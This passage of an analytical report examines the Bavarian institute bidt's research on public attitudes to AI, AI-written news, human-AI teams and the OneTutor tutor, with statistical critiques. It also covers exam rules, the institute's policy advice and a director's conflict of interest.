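Jungherr adds that views on police AI do not simply reflect attitudes to privacy. His statistical model does not test this claim because it includes trust in the police and in legal institutions, fear of crime and several other factors, but no measure of how much people care about privacy.

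He argues more broadly that governments can adopt and promote such technologies only if the public is permissive. People who do not expect technology to contribute much to their country's wealth, influence or security put little pressure on politicians to support it, and politicians, who live among them, may share their doubts. Germany is in the middle group of the nine countries on an index of these expectations.

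The survey can show what the public expects, but not how politicians respond, because it did not study them or their decisions. Nine countries are also too few to separate the effect of public opinion from the effects of wealth, industry and political systems.

Jungherr rejects the idea that Germans are uniformly sceptical of AI, and the ratings support this. He also says that Germany is less supportive than other countries, plausibly because Germans have less faith in technology as a source of national success. That fits the military results better than the police results, where Germans were more supportive than Americans, Britons and the French. A general lack of faith in technology should lower support in both areas, so the difference probably has more to do with how people in each country see their army and police.

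He advises governments to explain what technology contributes to society as a whole, instead of concentrating on single applications or narrow campaigns to teach people about AI. This advice assumes that raising people's expectations would also raise their support. An experiment could test that by telling some respondents about the benefits of AI, then asking all respondents about its use by the army or police and comparing the two groups' answers.

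## Studies of AI in news, work and universities, and the advice given to governments

In 2025, two bidt projects ran experiments, which can show what changes people's judgement in a way the surveys cannot. One used news articles, and the other studied people who worked alongside an AI system.

### Trust in news written by AI

Hannah Schmid-Petri and her team tested whether readers find an article less credible when they believe that generative AI wrote it. According to the bidt's annual report for 2025, readers generally found human authors more credible, and higher credibility made them more willing to turn to the article.

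The preference reversed among readers who were very positive about generative AI and thought the newspaper opposed their view. The annual report's example is a speed limit on German motorways, a long-running political dispute. Supporters of a limit who were keen on AI and expected the daily *Die Welt* to oppose the limit found the article more credible if they thought AI had written it.

The researchers explain this by the "machine heuristic", a mental shortcut by which people assume that a machine has no feelings or ideology and is therefore less biased. The assumption is often wrong, because an AI system can be biased by its training data or instructions, and a newspaper's editors would write those instructions.

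*Die Welt*'s critics may simply have rated its journalists lower, without thinking that machines are neutral. To separate the two explanations, the team would have to measure directly whether people believe machines are neutral, and it plans to improve that measure. A separate experiment, *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, gives the heuristic some support, because its participants thought AI journalists less biased, although they trusted human journalists more.

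The annual report gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the differences. These omissions matter most for the exception, which is based on a small part of the sample. If a quarter of 1,000 readers disagreed with the newspaper and a fifth of those were very positive about AI, only 50 people would be in that group.

The project's larger aim is to find out whether AI could act as a neutral messenger between hostile political camps. The first results are not encouraging, since AI gained credibility only among people who already liked it. The team plans further experiments with more news outlets, more topics and longer articles.

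### Working with AI recommendations

In the ETHYDE project, the bidt and the University of Hohenheim examine teams of people and AI systems. Participants in two experiments sorted cases into categories, with and without recommendations from an AI system. The first experiment used tables of data and the second used images. The researchers also tested whether it helped to have the system explain its recommendations or to let participants correct it.

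Participants classified more cases correctly and were more confident in their answers when they had the recommendations. Neither the explanations nor the chance to make corrections had a general effect on accuracy or trust, although most participants wanted the explanations and found them helpful. Explanations did help in certain cases, such as when participants had to notice that the system was wrong, but complex explanations tended to confuse people.

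The annual report gives no sample sizes for these experiments either, and researchers can miss a real effect in a small experiment. Suppose each group had 100 people and scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The margin of error for the difference between two groups would be 1.96 × 15 × √(2/100), or about 4 points, so the researchers would probably miss a three-point improvement. The successes in individual cases could also be due to chance. A researcher who tests 20 cases at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one significant result even if explanations do nothing.

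The bidt sees the higher scores as a sign of what mixed teams can achieve. The scores show that people do better with AI than alone, but the annual report does not give the system's own accuracy, so they do not show whether the team does better than the AI alone. If participants scored 70% alone, the system 90% and the two together 85%, the human would be making the result worse. In the 2021 survey, the most common preference was for AI to suggest and a human to decide, which protects people only if the human can recognise a bad suggestion.

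Another project, which ended in mid-2025, dealt with employees' willingness to share data with AI systems at work. The researchers found that employees share data continuously and in part passively. Consent given once, on the first day, is therefore a poor fit. They conclude that companies can introduce such systems successfully only if staff see a clear benefit and few risks, and know how far any monitoring goes. "Only" is too strong for studies of willingness to share, because a company can also impose a system that its staff dislike.

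### The AI tutor OneTutor

OneTutor is an AI tutor for university courses that students at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) built in a project course. Their supervisor, Alexander Pretschner, later co-founded the OneTutor company, according to TUM's *OneTutor startup supports students with AI-powered chat and quizzes*. Pretschner is a former chair of the bidt.

Lecturers upload their course material, and the software splits it into short passages. When a student asks a question in the chat, the software finds the relevant passages and sends them with the question to a general language model, which writes the answer. Lecturers can also publish quizzes that they write with the AI's help.

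The bidt's Think Tank is studying whether the AI tutor improves learning. The project is to run for four to six semesters, according to *KurzInfo Projekt AIffectiveness* (2025), a summary by Bavaria's virtual university (vhb). The bidt's *Ein KI-Tutor geht in die Lehre* (2026) covers the first semester, summer 2025, when 84 courses at ten universities used the tutor. The Think Tank ran four surveys and removed respondents who failed attention checks or gave the same answer throughout.

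| Survey | Who could answer | Responses | After removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the tool, first | Students with at least 20 interactions | 1,517 | 971 |
| In the tool, second | Students from the first survey who still used it from July | 845 | 415 |
| In class | Students whose lecturers shared the link | 284 | 270 |
| Lecturers | About 60 invited by the Think Tank | 31 | 31 |

In the second survey, 82% of students said that learning with the tutor was fun, 82% that it helped them understand difficult material, and 81% that it saved them time. For exam preparation, 86% found it helpful, about as many as found lecture notes helpful (87%). Yet more than half thought the course would have worked well without it.

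These figures come from 415 respondents, 8% of the roughly 5,200 students who logged in at least once. They are a favourable group, because anyone who tried the tutor and soon gave up never saw the questions.

Among the lecturers, 90% considered OneTutor a useful addition to their teaching and 84% would use it again in the same course. About three quarters said it made extra work, and half were dissatisfied with its quiz-writing function. The lecturers favoured generative AI from the start, as 97% thought it made sense in higher education.

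One in five of the 270 students in the class survey, or about 54, had not used the tutor. Of these, 78% thought other ways of learning were more effective, and 60% said the tutor did not suit their learning style. A quarter thought generative AI unsuitable for their subject, and 8% had problems with access. Few objected to AI as such, and three quarters had used other generative AI tools for learning. Because the group is small, the 78% figure has a margin of error of about 11 points.

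### Whether the tutor improves learning

The Think Tank measured perceived learning with three statements, including one about having learned a lot that was new, and averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 4. Users and non-users both scored about 3.4. This comparison could easily miss a benefit because the scores were already close to the maximum, many non-users had other AI tools, and the sample was small. If the standard deviation was 0.6, the margin of error for the difference between 216 users and 54 non-users would be about 0.18 points.

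An even larger problem is that students chose for themselves whether to use the tutor. The gap between the two groups therefore has two parts:

D = E + S

where D is the users' average score minus the non-users', E is what the tutor added to the users' scores, and S is the gap that would have existed without it. The study found that D is close to zero. If the two groups would have learned equally well anyway, the tutor had no effect. If the users would otherwise have scored 0.2 points lower than the non-users, the tutor added 0.2. If they were the keener students and would have scored 0.2 higher, it cost them 0.2. The survey cannot tell these cases apart, because nobody knows S.

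The bidt suggests in its annual report that the choice works well: students who benefit from the tutor use it, and the others do just as well with other methods. This requires S to be negative, meaning that users would have learned less than non-users without the tutor. The evidence for this is weak. In the second survey, 72% of users said the chat had contributed to their learning, which is consistent with a negative S, but they were judging their own progress.

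Other results fit it less well. Students who sent more chat messages than the median scored 3.51 on perceived learning, against 3.43 for the rest. When the Think Tank also counted quizzes, heavy users scored slightly lower than light users. Users were fonder of technology than non-users (2.6 against 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 4), so some may have chosen the tutor because they like new software rather than because they knew it would help them learn.

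The Think Tank could test its idea without forcing anyone to use the tutor by having lecturers remind a random half of their students about it. Suppose 80% of the reminded students use the tutor, compared with 60% of the others, and their average exam mark is one point higher. If the reminders had no other effect, the whole gain came from the extra 20% of students who used it, so the tutor raised their marks by about five points on average (1 ÷ 0.2). This test would need exam results, which the Think Tank could not link to its surveys for data protection reasons.

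In *Students and AI*, Kaim (2026) describes one of the stricter experiments on AI and learning, in which about 1,000 high school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutor version or without AI. The chatbot improved their practice results by 48% and the tutor version by 127%. The researchers then set a final exam and titled their study *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, warning against taking good practice results as proof of learning.

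Kaim also reports that a meta-analysis by Wang and Fan was retracted in May 2026 because of flaws in its methods. It is apparently the one the bidt's report cites as evidence that AI improves students' performance.

Newer figures come from Pretschner's own introductory lecture, which had about 1,200 first-semester students. Hoffmann (2026), in *18 months of an AI tutor*, reports that 34% of all students failed, compared with 28% of those who used OneTutor and 13% of those with at least 20 interactions. Students who give up on a course early rarely reach 20 interactions, so part of this gap would appear even if the tutor had no effect. Pretschner called the figures preliminary and found no correlation between how often students used the tool and their grades. Hoffmann, who works for the company, concludes that students and lecturers accept the tutor but that its effect on learning is still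 unclear.

### AI in examinations

Dirk Heckmann, a law professor at TUM and a director of the bidt, leads AFFAIRE, a project on the legal rules for AI at universities. In 2025 his team collected and analysed existing rules. They varied widely, so the same use of a chatbot could be allowed at one university and count as cheating at another. This variation makes exam results hard to compare. Clear provisions on generative AI were rare.

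The project opposes blanket bans because AI is already common in study and work, and says universities need precise, workable examination rules instead. Widespread use alone is a weak argument, since phones are common too and examiners ban them. A stronger argument is that some bans can't be enforced. An invigilator can keep AI out of an exam hall, but nobody can reliably keep it out of an essay written at home, where a ban mainly penalises students who obey it. This is a reason not to apply one rule to every exam, but it doesn't count against the Think Tank's earlier proposal to ban AI from some exams and test its use in others.

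Pretschner has considered a new kind of exam that would grade students on conversations in which they explain a concept to the AI tutor. Hoffmann reports that Pretschner has dropped the idea for now because students could have their own AI agents hold the conversations.

### Advice to ministries and parliament

Heckmann advises the Bavarian science ministry on reforming examination law and Pretschner advises it on AI tools for teaching, the subjects of these two projects. The bidt has also been a member of the Bavarian Alliance against Disinformation since 2024 and acts as its scientific partner. The state's digital and interior ministries founded the alliance.

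At federal level, Pretschner and Thomas Hess met the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, in October 2025. A second meeting followed two weeks later with a network of six German digitalisation research institutes. The network arranged to present a plan, led by Pretschner, for a joint research programme to the research minister, Dorothee Bär, in January 2026.

In 2025 the bidt drew on its own survey in a submission on a federal bill against digital violence, meaning abuse and threats online. Its researchers had asked 5,000 people about insults on social media. Almost half of those affected had never reported an insulting post, and more than a third gave uncertainty about the law as a reason. The team recommended simple procedures on the platforms themselves, with close links to the courts, and advised lawmakers to use account bans very sparingly.

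The survey supports only part of this advice. People who knew about the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires platforms to offer ways of reporting illegal content, were more likely to report insults. Finding the platforms easier to use made no significant difference. These results support telling people about their rights more than they support simplifying forms, although a quick route to a court might still help those who already want to act.

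In 2025 the bidt also developed a "policy brief", a short summary of research for political decision-makers. Its list of 2025 publications does not yet include one.

It is hard to tell how much all this influences policy. The bidt's account of its policy advice in 2025 lists meetings, talks and submissions, but no law, rule or budget decision that changed as a result. One government document suggests that its role in AI policy may be limited. In *Bayerische KI-Sicherheitsstrategie* (Mehring, 2025), the digital minister, Fabian Mehring, answered questions from a member of the state parliament on behalf of the Bavarian government. He said that officials had written the state's AI guidelines for public authorities using their own knowledge and talks with experts, and had commissioned no outside studies. He did not mention the bidt, though its researchers may have been among the experts.

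### The risks of regulation

In November 2025 Jungherr and Hess published a guest article in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* titled "Digitalisation carries risks, but so does regulation" (translated from German). Most internet users in the bidt's 2024 survey had wanted stricter rules for generative AI. The two positions are compatible, because a law can fail to provide the protection people want, or cost too much.

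In October 2025 the Bavarian government called for a moratorium on the whole EU AI Act until the law's faults are corrected, which goes much further than the article's title. Mehring argues that the Act slows innovation and burdens companies with unclear and contradictory requirements. The article appeared four weeks after the government's call, but the timing alone is not evidence that the government influenced it. The bidt does not always favour lighter rules. For example, its submission on digital violence called for stronger legal protection.

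### Independence

The bidt's directors advise the same ministry that provides most of its money. Researchers in that position may hesitate to criticise the ministry or choose subjects it likes. But the bidt does publish unwelcome results. Its 2025 Digitalbarometer found that people were dissatisfied with the progress of digital public services, for which the state is partly responsible.

Several checks protect the quality of the bidt's research, but they cover different things.

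| Safeguard | What it covers | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers from outside Bavaria | Applications for research projects | Finished reports and advice to ministers |
| The Academy's Project Advisory Board | Current and planned research | Directors' private business interests |
| Peer review at journals and conferences | Papers that researchers submit there | Reports that the bidt publishes itself |

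Pretschner chaired the bidt's board when its Think Tank studied OneTutor, a product of a company he had co-founded and where he is Chief Scientific Officer. The company lists both roles in *Rolling out AI tutors without studying their effects is irresponsible* and calls the study independent because the bidt chooses the questions, collects the data and interprets the results.

The bidt's own publications disclose less about the connection. Its study report does not mention it, and neither does its press release, *The AI tool OneTutor in higher education*, in which the head of the Think Tank praises the collaboration with the company as a role model. The project page, *AIffectiveness*, traces the tool to Pretschner's university chair but omits his role in the company.

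There is no sign that Pretschner influenced the results, and the report openly states that users and non-users did not differ in perceived learning. But he also advises the science ministry on AI tools for teaching, a market in which his company competes. In November 2025 he discussed such tools with the science minister, Markus Blume, in front of about 1,000 students at an event whose programme included OneTutor and the study's first results. The bidt could reduce the problem if every publication on OneTutor disclosed his interest and outside researchers reviewed the study's design and analysis.
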